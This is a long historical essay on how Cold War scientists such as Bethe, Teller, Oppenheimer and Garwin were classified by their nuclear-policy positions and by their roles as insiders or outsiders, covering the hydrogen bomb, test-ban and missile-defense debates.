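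Teller wanted the United States to keep testing, so better instruments would probably not have won him over. According to the London Review of Books, when Norris Bradbury asked him to stay at Los Alamos after the war, one of Teller's conditions was a commitment to at least a dozen nuclear tests a year. In 1963 he opposed even a treaty that allowed underground tests, arguing that the country needed atmospheric tests to develop a missile defense. He would have objected to losing those tests even if the Soviet Union had fully complied with the treaty.

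## Whether the three schools describe the scientists: rival classifications

Bethe and Teller fit Gilpin's scheme fairly well, since they opposed each other first over the hydrogen bomb and then over the test ban, but many of their colleagues are harder to place. Between 1962 and 1966, at least three other writers sorted the participants in the arms debate by different criteria and did not always group the same people together.

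### Levine's five schools

Robert Levine reviewed Gilpin's book in November 1962 and published his own classification three months later. He thought the book was sound except that it leaned toward Teller, and he gave examples. Gilpin, he wrote, took some delight in showing how the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin outmaneuvered the American scientists at Geneva. Gilpin also called one account of the dispute partisan because it took the finite containment side, though Levine thought it no less objective than Gilpin's own.

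Levine (1963), in *The Arms Debate*, sorted philosophers, politicians and strategists as well as physicists by whether they thought war or communism was the greater threat, and whether they thought the country should change the whole system or act at the margin of existing policy. These answers combine into four schools, and Levine added a fifth for people at the margin who did not rank either danger far above the other. Marcus Raskin, who had served on the National Security Council staff, described all five in a hostile review in the New York Review of Books.

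| School | What its members wanted | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-war systemists | Immediate disarmament, even if the Soviet Union did not follow | Bertrand Russell, Erich Fromm |
| Anti-war marginalists | Some nuclear arms for the present, with unilateral first steps toward negotiated disarmament | Charles Osgood, Jerome Wiesner |
| Middle marginalists | A force that could strike back after an attack, and less destruction if war came | Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn, Edward Teller, Levine himself |
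| Anti-communist marginalists | Readiness to fight communism in all kinds of war, with little violence if possible | Robert Strausz-Hupé |
| Anti-communist systemists | The defeat of communism by any method, including nuclear war | Barry Goldwater |

Levine's scale puts Teller in the middle because it also had to accommodate Goldwater, a senator who wanted to take territory from the communist countries. Teller was a moderate by comparison, whereas Gilpin had compared him only with other scientists. Levine had found Gilpin too close to Teller, yet he told his readers that he belonged to Teller's school himself.

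Levine's second question doesn't fit Teller very well. Teller wanted better weapons and shelters, which were changes at the margin, but he expected the arms race to end only when the Soviet Union became an open society. That would have changed the system about as much as anything Russell proposed.

Raskin objected to the first question because he thought a scale with war at one end and communism at the other misrepresented some of the anti-war marginalists, such as Arthur Waskow, who believed that disarmament and political freedom depended on each other. He also complained that Levine never said how many weapons each position required. Gilpin's description of the finite containment school also omits this number.

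In December 1963, the New York Review of Books printed a reply from Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force. He cited the page on which Levine wrote that the anti-war marginalists valued freedom highly but did not think military power helped it. So Levine did not misquote them, but his scale still doesn't work for someone who thinks peace and freedom depend on each other, because that person cannot say which is in greater danger.

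Raskin would have preferred to divide the debaters by who paid them. He thought most defense specialists justified whatever weapons their employers had decided to build, and that a real debate would need almost entirely different participants. Wohlstetter pointed out that Wiesner had run a laboratory at MIT on defense contracts. Herbert York and George Kistiakowsky, whom Raskin quoted with approval, had also taken Defense Department money. People with the same funder disagreed sharply, so pay is a poor guide to a scientist's opinions. It may be a better guide to which opinions officials hear, which later writers addressed by separating insiders from outsiders.

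### Eight schools or two camps

A May 1966 article in *Proceedings*, the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute, arranged eight schools around a nearly closed circle, adapted from a horseshoe-shaped diagram in Levine's book. It sorted them mainly by what they thought nuclear weapons were good for. Radical pacifists, at one end, allowed no use at all. Next came people who accepted a small force to deter an attack on the United States, then those who also wanted to deter attacks on allies, and then those increasingly willing to use the weapons in battle. At the other end was preventive war, which no prominent writer advocated.

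The circle separates people whom Gilpin put together in his finite containment school. It places York and Wiesner under minimum deterrence, and Bethe partly there and partly in the neighboring school, whose members wanted the United States to reduce tension by making the first concessions. But the General Advisory Committee of 1949 had asked for battlefield atomic weapons, and Conant wanted larger conventional forces to defend Europe. By the 1966 criteria, those views belong to the "extended deterrence" school, which rejected minimum deterrence as too weak. Gilpin's school therefore covers two strategies, one for protecting the United States and another for protecting its allies as well.

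Teller appears in the "forward strategy" school, whose members wanted to pressure the communist countries and continue the arms race. Morton Halperin, whom Levine had classed with Teller, is in a separate group that preferred conventional forces for local wars. Both schemes classify Wiesner in roughly the same way.

Bending the line into a circle was meant to show that the extremes resemble each other, because both reduce policy to a single goal and a stark choice. Wohlstetter's letter provides some evidence for this, since he noticed that Goldwater, Waskow and a former Air Force chief of staff all attacked the civilian analysts in similar terms. Still, a pacifist and a believer in massive retaliation would disagree about nearly every weapon, so drawing them as neighbors is misleading.

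The article cautioned against applying the model too rigidly, since the schools overlap and many people could go in two of them. It also left aside whether a person's position came from their values or their analysis of the threat, on the grounds that the person usually doesn't know. Leaving this out makes people easier to classify, but the mixture of values and analysis was Gilpin's main subject, and without it the scheme cannot explain how Bethe and Teller drew opposite conclusions from the same physics.

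Herman Wolk divided scientists into two camps in his 1962 article for the Air & Space Forces Association. One thought continued arms competition would doom the planet, and the other thought the country had to run the nuclear risk for the sake of deterrence. Two camps are enough to describe a debate over a treaty, which people ultimately support or oppose, but too few for October 1949, when opponents of the hydrogen bomb disagreed over whether to renounce it unconditionally. Wolk himself thought it was as dangerous to generalize about scientists as about soldiers or journalists.

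### Five scientists at four dates

The simplest way to check Gilpin's scheme is to follow a few people through it. The dates below are the end of the war, the hydrogen bomb debate, the Oppenheimer hearing and the test-ban talks. The first column covers the months after Hiroshima because, according to Galison and Bernstein, no Los Alamos scientist had expressed doubts during the war about working toward a hydrogen bomb.

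| Scientist | Late 1945 | Late 1949 | 1954 | 1960 | Moved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | Control | Finite containment | Finite containment | Out of government and hard to place | Once |
| Bethe | Control | Finite containment | Finite containment | Finite containment | Once |
| Fermi | Control, going by his panel's advice | Finite containment | Finite containment | Died in November 1954 | Once |
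| Szilard | Control | Control | Control | Between control and finite containment | Partway |
| Teller | Military superiority, with some hope of control | Military superiority | Military superiority | Military superiority | No |

These men changed their positions more than the table shows. Fermi recommended work on the hydrogen bomb in October 1944, joined a panel that advised against it in September 1945, and was urging the work again by early 1947. In October 1949 he called the weapon evil, and after Truman's decision he helped with the calculations. Oppenheimer reversed himself about as often. Bethe took out a patent on the device the same year he came out against it.

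Oppenheimer, Bethe and Fermi all left the control school after the war, as hopes for the international plan faded, but they left at different times. Bethe later said that Oppenheimer had realized by early 1947, well before Bethe himself and most of their colleagues, that the Soviet attitude made international control impossible.

Galison and Bernstein sort the dates instead of the people. They divide the story into five stages:

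1. Until Hiroshima, the physicists treated the hydrogen bomb as a natural goal of their work.
2. From August 1945 to early 1947, most of the leading ones opposed it or lost interest.
3. After the Baruch Plan failed, they supported slow research.
4. The Soviet test of August 1949 split them.
5. The Korean War and the 1951 design brought many opponents into the project and quieted most of the rest.

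Galison and Bernstein think the common view that the scientists formed two fixed camps relies too heavily on the transcript of the 1954 Oppenheimer hearing, in which witnesses spoke for or against him.

The stages explain why so many people changed their minds at about the same time, but not why the same Soviet explosion pushed some scientists toward the hydrogen bomb and others away from it in the fall of 1949. The physicists Arthur Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer had all signed the September 1945 advice against the weapon. By the end of October 1949, Compton and Lawrence wanted it, while Fermi and Oppenheimer opposed it. The 1945 advice alone would put all four in the control school, and nothing in it shows how they would later split.

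Some scientists switched sides within weeks. Early that October, Alvarez and Lawrence told Rabi about their plans for a reactor to supply the hydrogen bomb program, and Alvarez recalled him saying it was good to see "the first team back". By the end of the month, Rabi had signed the minority annex with Fermi. Alvarez had also counted on the Berkeley theorist Robert Serber, but when they had lunch with Oppenheimer during the committee's meeting, Serber took Oppenheimer's side.

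Personal influence accounts for some of this. The political scientist Warner Schilling interviewed Oppenheimer in June 1957, in one of the interviews later used in Young and Schilling's *Super Bomb*. Oppenheimer recalled that Conant "just wouldn't have this" and suggested that it had been a mistake to go along with him. If he and Lilienthal were right about Conant's influence, what a scientist signed on October 30, 1949, reflects both his own beliefs and the influence of others present.

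### Bethe's return to the bomb

Bethe's case shows how hard it can be to tell a change of conduct from a change of principle. Talks with Weisskopf and another physicist, George Placzek, kept him out of the project in October 1949.

On February 14, 1950, two weeks after Truman's announcement, Bethe wrote to Norris Bradbury at Los Alamos that developing the hydrogen bomb was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security". He added that he would take no further part in discussions of the weapon, though a war might change his mind.

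Lewis Strauss hoped the Fuchs case would change Bethe's mind sooner. He planned to show Bethe parts of the spy's confession, which he believed would "straighten Bethe out", in the words of the FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. The case had no such effect. The Korean War brought Bethe back as a consultant. Once there was a workable design, he regarded the hydrogen bomb as technically certain and the project as a race with the Soviet Union that he wanted the United States to win.

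Bethe's principles arguably stayed the same. Before the war began, he had named war as a possible reason for returning, and he had always allowed that the country might need the bomb if the Soviet Union was likely to get it. On this view, he was a finite containment scientist throughout, who accepted a weapon reluctantly and kept looking for limits.

Bethe's article of April 1950 is harder to reconcile with his return. He wrote that in a war fought with hydrogen bombs Americans "would lose far more than our lives", because they would also lose their liberties and human values. A working design did not weaken this argument, and it brought such a war closer. Bethe evidently decided that a Soviet monopoly would be worse, which was a reasonable judgment but not one that anybody could have predicted from the article.

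The case also exposes a weakness in Gilpin's middle school, "finite containment". Bethe opposed the hydrogen bomb, worked on it and then campaigned to stop tests of such weapons, and the category covers all three. A category this broad is hard to prove wrong and of little help in predicting what a member will do next.

Working on a weapon does not show that a scientist wanted it. Rabi consulted for Project Matterhorn, the hydrogen bomb group that John Wheeler set up at Princeton. Fermi did calculations with Ulam that strengthened the case against the bomb's original design.

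### Habits and beliefs that crossed the schools

Schilling (1962), in *Scientists, Foreign Policy, and Politics*, paid more attention to what scientists had in common. One shared habit was to treat any assignment as permission to take on the whole problem. In the early days of MIT's Radiation Laboratory, when one scientist was told, as he often was, that the reason for a request was Washington's business, he would work on something else until somebody explained the reason. At the Oppenheimer hearing, the chairman asked the physicist Jerrold Zacharias about an electronics study that began to make recommendations on foreign policy, and whether an official would be wrong to tell its director to stick to electronics. Zacharias answered that he would not direct a project restricted to electronics.

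General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, disliked this habit. Some of the scientists even advised him on garbage collection at Los Alamos. He kept each group's work separate partly because he feared that scientists who saw the whole project would never do their own jobs.

The habit could also be very useful. In 1935 a British committee looking for ways to destroy aircraft or their crews asked Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could do it. He reported that they apparently could not. He added, without being asked, that the defenders would first have to find the aircraft, and that radio waves might help with that. This suggestion led to British radar.

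Oppenheimer and Teller both had the habit of moving from technical questions to policy. In August 1945 Oppenheimer reported to the secretary of war on the technical prospects of atomic weapons, and added that the nation's safety could rest only on "making future wars impossible". Teller's 1960 essay on arms control moved from detecting explosions in limestone caverns to limited war and the end of secrecy. Schilling's observation helps explain why physicists of every school gave advice on foreign policy, but not why their advice differed, since they all shared the habit.

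Galison and Bernstein add that most physicists on both sides believed that physicists mattered politically and that secrecy harmed both science and democratic government. The physicists still disagreed about how openly to debate the hydrogen bomb, and these disagreements did not match the division into schools.

A scientist's position on the bomb was a poor guide to their view of secrecy. Karl Compton, a former president of MIT, wanted the bomb and urged Truman to keep his decision secret. His brother Arthur also wanted it but called for a full public discussion. The opponents were divided too. Conant and Oppenheimer wanted a public debate. Bethe at first did not, because he feared a controversy would push the Soviet Union into a race. Szilard thought the public was not ready to judge the question and wanted to wait until the government had made Moscow a generous peace offer.

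Wohlstetter went further than Schilling in his 1963 essay "Scientists, Seers and Strategy", denying that knowing physics gave anyone authority on strategy. Glenn Seaborg, by then chairman of the AEC, had more confidence in scientists. Schilling quotes his remark that it might be easier for a capable scientist to learn political reality than for a politician to learn science.

The 1949 debate partly supports Wohlstetter. The annexes did not address whether American bombs would survive a surprise attack, the kind of question he later studied at RAND. The physicists had no special authority on strategy, but it is not clear who did. The military had little to offer. Robert LeBaron, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the AEC, admitted in November 1949 that military analysts had not thought deeply about how they might use the new bomb.

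If Wohlstetter was right, scientists' views on strategy do not need their own classification, and Levine and *Proceedings* could reasonably put physicists on the same chart as philosophers and generals. The case for Gilpin's narrower scheme is that officials still had to ask physicists whether a bomb would work or an instrument would detect a test, and the physicists often included political advice in their answers.

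### How well Gilpin's scheme does

Two careful readers would probably agree on who belonged to the military-superiority school in 1960, because its members openly opposed a test ban. They would have more trouble distinguishing the control school from the finite-containment school. One reader could place Szilard in the finite-containment school because he had accepted missiles by 1960, while another could place him in the control school because he still wanted disarmament. Gilpin's definitions would not settle which reader was right.

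Oppenheimer's 1954 hearing roughly shows how well a scientist's or official's position on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 predicted later conduct. No opponent of the bomb testified against him. Among its supporters, eight testified against him, five testified for him, and Arthur Compton sent a letter affirming his loyalty. Von Neumann, who did not think any weapon could be too large, testified for him. Opposition to the bomb therefore predicted a witness's behavior much better than support did. However, the hearing concerned Oppenheimer's loyalty, which a witness could accept while thinking his advice badly wrong.

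Positions on nuclear testing are a fairer check. Teller and Bethe took the sides their schools would suggest, but Arthur Compton, who had favored the hydrogen bomb since 1947 or 1948, asked the White House to halt testing after the Bravo explosion of March 1954. York, Livermore's first director, is also hard to place. By 1963 Raskin was quoting him as saying that the dilemma of growing military power and shrinking security had "no technical solution". York had taken the Livermore job as a young physicist, so the job may never have been good evidence of his politics.

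Gilpin's scheme fits two pieces of evidence that came too late for him to use. Teller opposed the 1963 treaty, and he was still far from Bethe in the 1966 *Proceedings* circle. This evidence supports the scheme only modestly, because Bethe and Teller were the best-known opponents in the test-ban dispute and the easiest to classify correctly.

The scheme describes the three arguments more reliably than it sorts the people who made them. This matters for Gilpin's proposal that officials set opposed scientists against each other, because an official who chose advisers by their past positions could easily have ended up with two who agreed. Lawrence, for example, was on record against the hydrogen bomb in September 1945, but four years later he lobbied for it in Washington.

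## Public-interest science: advice, dissent and the charge of dependence

Gilpin and Levine sorted scientists by what they wanted the government to do, but in the early 1970s two young physicists, Frank von Hippel and Joel Primack, sorted them by the audience they addressed. An insider advises officials in the executive branch, usually in confidence, while an outsider takes an issue to Congress, the courts or the public. The same person can be both. Bethe and Teller had disagreed about nuclear weapons since 1949, but this scheme classed them in much the same way because both advised officials in secret and argued their cases in print.

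Gilpin wanted to improve the advice officials received. Von Hippel and Primack were more concerned with what officials did with that advice and whether the public heard it. The historian Benjamin Wilson has since raised the more hostile question of whether the same advisers were as independent as they seemed.

### The case against confidential advice

*Public Interest Science* (von Hippel and Primack, 1972), an article in the journal *Science*, argued that the executive branch received most of the technical advice on public policy, which gave it power over a Congress and a public that knew less. It argued that independent scientists could restore some balance by advising citizens directly, much as some lawyers had begun to represent the public interest in court. The two physicists expected this to be harder than public-interest law, because scientists have to reach a distracted public through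 newspapers and broadcasters that officials can use almost whenever they like, while a lawyer can count on a judge's full attention.

In the book that followed, *Advice and Dissent* (1974), Primack and von Hippel examined disputes over a supersonic airliner, missile defense, pesticides, artificial sweeteners, chemical weapons and nuclear reactors. In every case, they wrote, officials had ignored or publicly misrepresented much of the most important advice. They also found that scientists' public actions influenced the outcome much more than advisers' private advice. The second finding is weaker than it looks, because they chose issues already under national debate. They conceded in the 1972 article that they could as easily have listed protests that had little effect.

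Some officials misreported their advisers' views. In August 1970 the director of the airliner program told a congressional committee that the government's scientific authorities saw no evidence that the plane would do significant environmental harm. A presidential review panel had already reported that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the plane's sonic booms intolerable. The administration had released that report eight months late, and only because Representative Henry Reuss kept asking for it.

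Advisers could also mislead the public without any help. In 1968 a National Academy of Sciences committee wrote about sonic booms in such a way that The New York Times reported the damage as "very small". The committee had meant that a single boom was unlikely to damage a particular building. In *Advising or Legitimizing*, the part of the book on the misuse of advice, Primack and von Hippel estimated how often people would be under a boom if 400 of the planes each flew 10,000 miles a day, along paths 50 miles wide, over country with 60 people per square mile:

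400 × 10,000 × 50 × 60 × 365 ≈ 4.4 trillion times a year

They rounded this up to 5 trillion. After government tests over several cities, damage awards had come to about $600 for every million times a person was under a boom. At that rate, damages would be $3 billion a year. A lower official figure of $222 gives about $1 billion. Both totals are generous because they assume the planes always flew at supersonic speed over the United States, but even a tenth of the lower one would be hard to call very small.

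Other officials suppressed a finding by asking for more study. In 1966 a laboratory under government contract reported that the weed killer 2,4,5-T caused birth defects. The government kept sending the report back for three and a half years, while American forces used the chemical to defoliate parts of South Vietnam. When a manufacturer suggested that an impurity was to blame, scientists needed only about six weeks to repeat the experiments.

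The advisers in the cyclamate case seem to have been too obliging. Cyclamates were artificial sweeteners that caused cancer in animals, and the secretary of health wanted to keep some of them on sale for treating diabetes and obesity. His advisory committee agreed that the medical benefits outweighed the possible harm. After a congressional investigation, the committee reviewed essentially the same evidence again and found no acceptable proof of any benefit.

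### Why advisers kept quiet

Most advisers said nothing when officials misled the public. In *The Advisor's Dilemma*, another chapter of the book, Primack and von Hippel went through the usual reasons for this silence. Some advisers compared themselves to lawyers, who must keep a client's secrets. The two physicists replied that this comparison made the public the opposing party, and that nearly all the lawyers were on one side.

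Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, chaired a secret review of the supersonic airliner for President Nixon and then testified against the plane in Congress, relying on public sources. He justified speaking out with the same comparison, saying he felt like "a lawyer who has many clients" and could serve Congress too, as long as he did not use what he had learned in confidence from the administration.

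Other advisers said the president was responsible for policy because the whole country had elected him, so they only had to keep him well informed. Primack and von Hippel called this a theory of elected dictatorship. Voters can hardly judge a president's decision if nobody will tell them what his experts advised.

They took more seriously the worry that an adviser who went public might lose his access and be replaced by a yes-man. But they thought advisers overestimated what waiting would achieve. An adviser in the middle of a fight learns how hard it is to change anything, but he is still hopeful about his influence in the next one, so he may keep waiting and never use his influence at all.

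In the summer of 1966, Jason, a group of academic defense consultants, reported in secret that the bombing of North Vietnam was ineffective and proposed an electronically monitored barrier along South Vietnam's northern border as a better way to stop supplies. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara used their conclusions to argue against more bombing but did not persuade President Johnson. The military adopted part of the barrier and went on bombing. One of the study's leaders later resigned from all his advisory posts and told Primack and von Hippel that he had been "a dupe."

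### Ten years of advice against missile defense

The dispute over antiballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming warheads, is the most useful case in the book because the same scientists worked as insiders until 1967 and then took the issue to the public.

In November 1957, weeks after Sputnik, the Army proposed to turn its antiaircraft missile into a missile defense within three years, at a cost of $6.7 billion. Eisenhower consulted his science advisers and refused because the technology was inadequate. Kennedy attacked him for this during the 1960 campaign, but as president he listened to his own science advisers and refused too. In late 1965 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for a smaller system against China, which had tested its first bomb the year before. Johnson also refused, partly because a $20 billion program would have strained the budget.

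The advisers' main technical argument was that an attacker could defeat a defense more cheaply than a defender could improve it. Suppose an attacker sends ten warheads, each with nine light decoys that look the same on radar. A defender who cannot tell them apart has to shoot at all of them:

10 × (1 + 9) = 100 interceptors

Each extra warhead with its decoys then forces the defender to buy ten more interceptors. An attacker could also put several warheads on one missile. The Pentagon was developing such missiles in case the Soviet Union built its own defense.

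Pressure to build some kind of missile defense kept growing. In 1966 the Senate added $167.9 million that the administration had not requested and did not spend. The next year McNamara brought together everyone who had served as presidential science adviser or as the Pentagon's director of research and engineering to give Johnson their views. All of them opposed deployment except John Foster, who held the Pentagon post at the time.

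On September 14, 1967, Nixon threatened to make the lack of a missile defense an issue in the 1968 presidential election. Four days later McNamara announced a "light" system against China, soon known as Sentinel. In the same speech he warned of "a kind of mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry and named seven scientists who had advised against a heavy system to stop a Soviet attack, but he didn't mention that six of them had also opposed the light system.

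This history counts against Primack and von Hippel's low opinion of confidential advice. For ten years insiders helped persuade three presidents not to deploy a missile defense, and for most of that time the public took little interest. The insiders lost when an election was approaching and Johnson faced a political problem that calculations about decoys could not solve.

### The 1968 article and the suburbs

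Several of the losing advisers, notably Bethe, Wiesner and York, now helped take the issue to Congress and the public. Bethe and Garwin criticized the system in a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1967 and turned it into an article for the March 1968 Scientific American. Without using classified information, they explained in some detail how an enemy could get missiles past the defense.

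Cahn's *Scientists and the ABM* (1971), an MIT doctoral thesis in political science, drew on the participants' own accounts of the episode. Bethe said he spent the ten days before the talk telephoning Defense Department officials to urge them to clear it, and that Foster gave up a Saturday golf date to clear it personally. But Garwin said he had sent the talk to Foster only "for comment, not clearance".

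The two co-authors thus disagreed about whether they had needed permission to publish their article. An insider who wanted to speak out evidently had no clear rules to follow. Foster also deserves some credit, since he supported missile defense but still cleared an article attacking it. Cahn's thesis adviser, George Rathjens, was a prominent critic of the system, but this story does not particularly favor his side.

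According to *When Outsiders Can Be Effective*, a later chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, the article convinced many previously uninvolved scientists, who carried the argument further. The public paid attention instead because the Army planned to put interceptors with multimegaton hydrogen bombs in the suburbs of large cities, and scientists near Chicago and elsewhere pointed out that one of the bombs might explode by accident. Residents organized against the sites around Chicago, Seattle and Boston. In *Insiders and outsiders*, Wilson (2014) describes arms control experts who joined the residents' rallies while still using their connections at the White House.

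In March 1969 President Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and moved it away from the cities. Its main purpose was now to protect the silos of America's long-range Minuteman missiles.

Von Hippel and Primack themselves reported that most experts considered an accidental explosion a minor issue. People who had ignored years of argument about the arms race responded to one of the least important objections because it concerned their own neighborhoods. Primack and von Hippel also urged scientists to keep a sense of proportion in public, and this campaign was not a very good example of that. They could answer that the campaign drew scrutiny to the whole program, and that Congress and the press then took up the more serious objections.

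### The Pentagon's experts

Until 1969, senators heard mostly from one side. The Senate Armed Services Committee called no witnesses against the administration's proposals at its 1968 hearings. The Foreign Relations Committee then set up a subcommittee under Senator Albert Gore. In March 1969 the subcommittee heard from Bethe, York and two former presidential science advisers, James Killian and George Kistiakowsky.

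The witnesses said that even Chinese missiles could get through the defense and that building it might start a new arms race. Opponents increasingly emphasized the first objection, hoping that technical arguments would persuade members of Congress whatever their politics. The tactic resembled those Gilpin had described. A legislator who heard only about decoys and radar might not have realized that some of the witnesses would probably have opposed the system even if it worked.

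Senator J. William Fulbright asked Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird to name independent scientists who supported Safeguard. Laird sent a list of eight, and Gore invited four of them. One of the four, Detlev Bronk, who chaired the Pentagon's science board, declined, saying his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified". Teller and Wigner testified in favor, but they saw Safeguard as a step toward defending the whole population against a Soviet attack, a goal Nixon had expressly ruled out.

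The fourth, Gordon MacDonald, belonged to the President's Science Advisory Committee. He would accept a very limited deployment if the government also developed a better system for protecting missiles. Nearly all the committee's other members thought Safeguard was senseless, but the administration asked them to keep their views confidential.

Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard had led the review that produced Safeguard. When Fulbright asked which outside scientists he had consulted, Packard could name only Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist. Two days later Panofsky told the subcommittee that he had run into Packard at an airport and they had talked for about half an hour. He then explained at length why he thought the decision was unwise. Packard later supplied a list of other people consulted, which included the President's Science Advisory Committee, whose members had given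 their views three days after Nixon's announcement.

In August 1969 the Senate approved the first two sites on Vice President Spiro Agnew's tie-breaking vote. The administration asked for more sites the following year, and Foster told Gore's subcommittee that he had asked a group of scientists, including opponents of the system, to put politics aside and say whether the equipment would work. He said they had reported that it "will do the job that the Department of Defense wants to do".

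Two members of the group, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to Gore that the group had not said this. Goldberger testified that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", meaning it made no sense from any direction. When a senator asked Drell whether he simply had a low opinion of Soviet capabilities, Drell replied that he had a low opinion of Safeguard's capabilities.

The Pentagon released the group's report a month later. The members believed that engineers could devise a more cost-effective way to defend the Minuteman missiles, and they had not agreed on how well Safeguard would protect cities against China. They had not quite said that the system would fail, so Foster may have been thinking of a narrower technical finding. But he had presented the report as supporting the program, and two of the group's members had now told the Senate that it did not.

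The missile defense debate also offers a needed test of Gilpin's schools, because it arose after he wrote. Teller and Wigner supported missile defense and Bethe opposed it, as their positions on the hydrogen bomb would suggest. The scheme fits York and Foster less well, since both had directed the Livermore laboratory but they took opposite sides. Baucom, a historian of missile defense, includes a passage stressing that highly knowledgeable people stood on both sides. This is easy to forget when reading *Advice and Dissent*, which plainly sides with the critics.

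In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defenses. In his Peace Magazine obituary, *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, von Hippel credits public opposition to nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs. Safeguard's supporters had argued that it would be a useful bargaining chip, which could also explain the treaty.

### The Operations Research Society's complaint

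In September 1971 the Operations Research Society of America, a professional body for people who analyze military and business decisions, published a long attack on scientists who had testified against Safeguard. None of them belonged to the society. Albert Wohlstetter, who had testified to Congress in support of Safeguard, had asked the society to investigate.

The main technical dispute was about how many of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet surprise attack in the mid-1970s. Rathjens had told senators that about a quarter would survive. Wohlstetter had calculated about 5 percent:

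1,000 × 0.25 = 250 missiles

1,000 × 0.05 = 50 missiles

The society largely sided with Wohlstetter and judged that the critics had often been misleading or wrong. It also published guidelines under which analysts were to follow their employer's confidentiality rules and report a study's results only to its sponsor unless the sponsor allowed otherwise.

Von Hippel and Primack replied that the society had based a broad, unjustified condemnation on a very narrow technical issue. Several technical experts made similar criticisms, which senators placed in the Congressional Record. Some senior advisers and officials who had not publicly taken sides also thought the society's report was biased and missed the main point.

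The critics had the better argument about the decision as a whole. Even if Wohlstetter was right and only fifty Minutemen survived, the United States would also have had submarines and bombers, and Congress still needed to know whether Safeguard could save many more of the missiles. But a fivefold difference in surviving missiles is large. Primack and von Hippel wanted scientists to be as accurate in public as in their research, and by that standard a wrong survival figure was worth correcting even if the conclusion stood.

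They also had good reason to dislike the guidelines, because an analyst who reported only to his sponsor could never have done what Drell and Goldberger did. Primack and von Hippel preferred a code that Congress had adopted for government employees in 1958, which put loyalty to moral principle and country above loyalty to a government department.

### When outsiders succeeded

Outsiders had an easy time when the government had little at stake. In 1968 a group of Colorado scientists revealed that the Army was storing nerve gas under the approach path to Denver's airport. The Army planned to send the gas across the country by train and dump it in the Atlantic. After an outcry, it promised to destroy the gas in Colorado instead. The work stalled when people stopped paying attention, and the Army agreed to proceed only in the summer of 1973, after Denver residents complained again.

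Programs worth billions of dollars were harder to stop. Opponents had a better chance when many people could see a danger to themselves, as with hydrogen bombs in the suburbs, and when the public was already suspicious. Some scientists had attacked the supersonic airliner for years with little effect until the new environmental movement took up the cause.

If an issue was too technical to excite the public, scientists could try the courts. About half a dozen scientists organized the Environmental Defense Fund's campaign against the insecticide DDT, and more than a hundred expert witnesses supported it. The judges usually decided whether an agency had considered the evidence properly, not whether DDT was safe, and if the agency had not, they told it to try again. The cases put the scientists' arguments on the record and embarrassed the agency, and the federal government eventually banned nearly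 all uses of DDT.

Unknown scientists also had to convince people that they were not cranks. Some quoted government reports that contradicted the official line. The Colorado group sent agencies lists of specific technical questions and challenged them to show why the public was safe. This was clever because the scientists did not have to prove that a danger existed, but it can also be unfair, since no agency can answer every question about every risk.

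Primack and von Hippel proposed two rules for each role.

| Role | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | Tell the public about government policies that may threaten its health and welfare | Speak out when officials obstruct public debate by misrepresenting or suppressing information |
| Outsider | Do not lend your authority to a political position without giving the technical grounds | Be as accurate in public as in scientific work |

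The second rule for insiders is easier to apply. Drell and Goldberger followed it when Foster misreported their group. The first is much broader, because nearly any weapons policy may threaten the public. Teller believed that a test ban would, so under this rule he had as much reason as Bethe to go to the newspapers. Primack and von Hippel should perhaps have welcomed that, since they wanted open debate.

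Neither rule covers what an adviser should do when the facts he needs are classified. Garwin could argue against the airliner from public sources, but someone who knew of a secret flaw in a warhead could not have done the same.

### Three kinds of activism

In *Disrupting Science* (2008), a study of American scientists and the military from 1945 to 1975, the sociologist Kelly Moore divides activist scientists by their views of a scientist's responsibility. One group, the moral individualists, thought each scientist should follow their own conscience in deciding which work to refuse. The Society for Social Responsibility in Science, founded in 1949 with Quaker support, took this approach.

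Other scientists thought they should give citizens neutral information and let them draw their own conclusions. Starting in 1958, the biologist Barry Commoner and his colleagues in St. Louis did this with information about fallout. Radical scientists, who organized in 1969 in the group later called Science for the People, thought better information would change little while the military and large companies controlled research.

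The Colorado committee, with its lists of technical questions, was close to the information providers. Primack and von Hippel are harder to classify because they insisted on accuracy but also told scientists to form alliances with citizens' groups and use political and legal pressure, which goes well beyond supplying neutral facts. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in the spring of 1969, also combined the two approaches. According to its *Ask a Scientist*, the group's first reports covered missile defense and multiple-warhead missiles, and it later went to court over reactor safety.

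Moore's scheme distinguishes among people whom Primack and von Hippel grouped together as outsiders, but it is little help in understanding Bethe or Garwin, who never stopped advising the government. The radicals distrusted such advisers, and Wilson's book provides some historical support for that distrust.

### Wilson's charge

In *Strange Stability*, Wilson (2025) argues that scientists who presented themselves as independent opponents of the arms race served the military-industrial complex that profited from it. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*, he said that the advisers represented powerful institutions, including very successful weapons contractors, and that many of these arrangements were hidden from the public. In 1963, Marcus Raskin had also blamed pay for the opinions of defense specialists, but Wilson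 was able to draw on archives.

The advisers' central idea was "strategic stability", a condition in which neither side would strike first, even in a crisis. Like minimum deterrence, it depended on protecting the weapons needed for retaliation. Wilson finds that strategists wanted to protect these weapons before they had a theory of stability, and then used the theory flexibly, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons.

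He also says the advisers "always argued for" more research and development to make better weapons. Matias (2026) quotes Wilson's name for this, the "doctrine of development without deployment", in *Strange Stability*, an essay prompted by the book and by current warnings about AI. Scientists who followed the doctrine would oppose fielding a missile defense but support research on the next one. The Publishers Weekly reviewer read the book as arguing that the scientists had a financial incentive to escalate the arms race.

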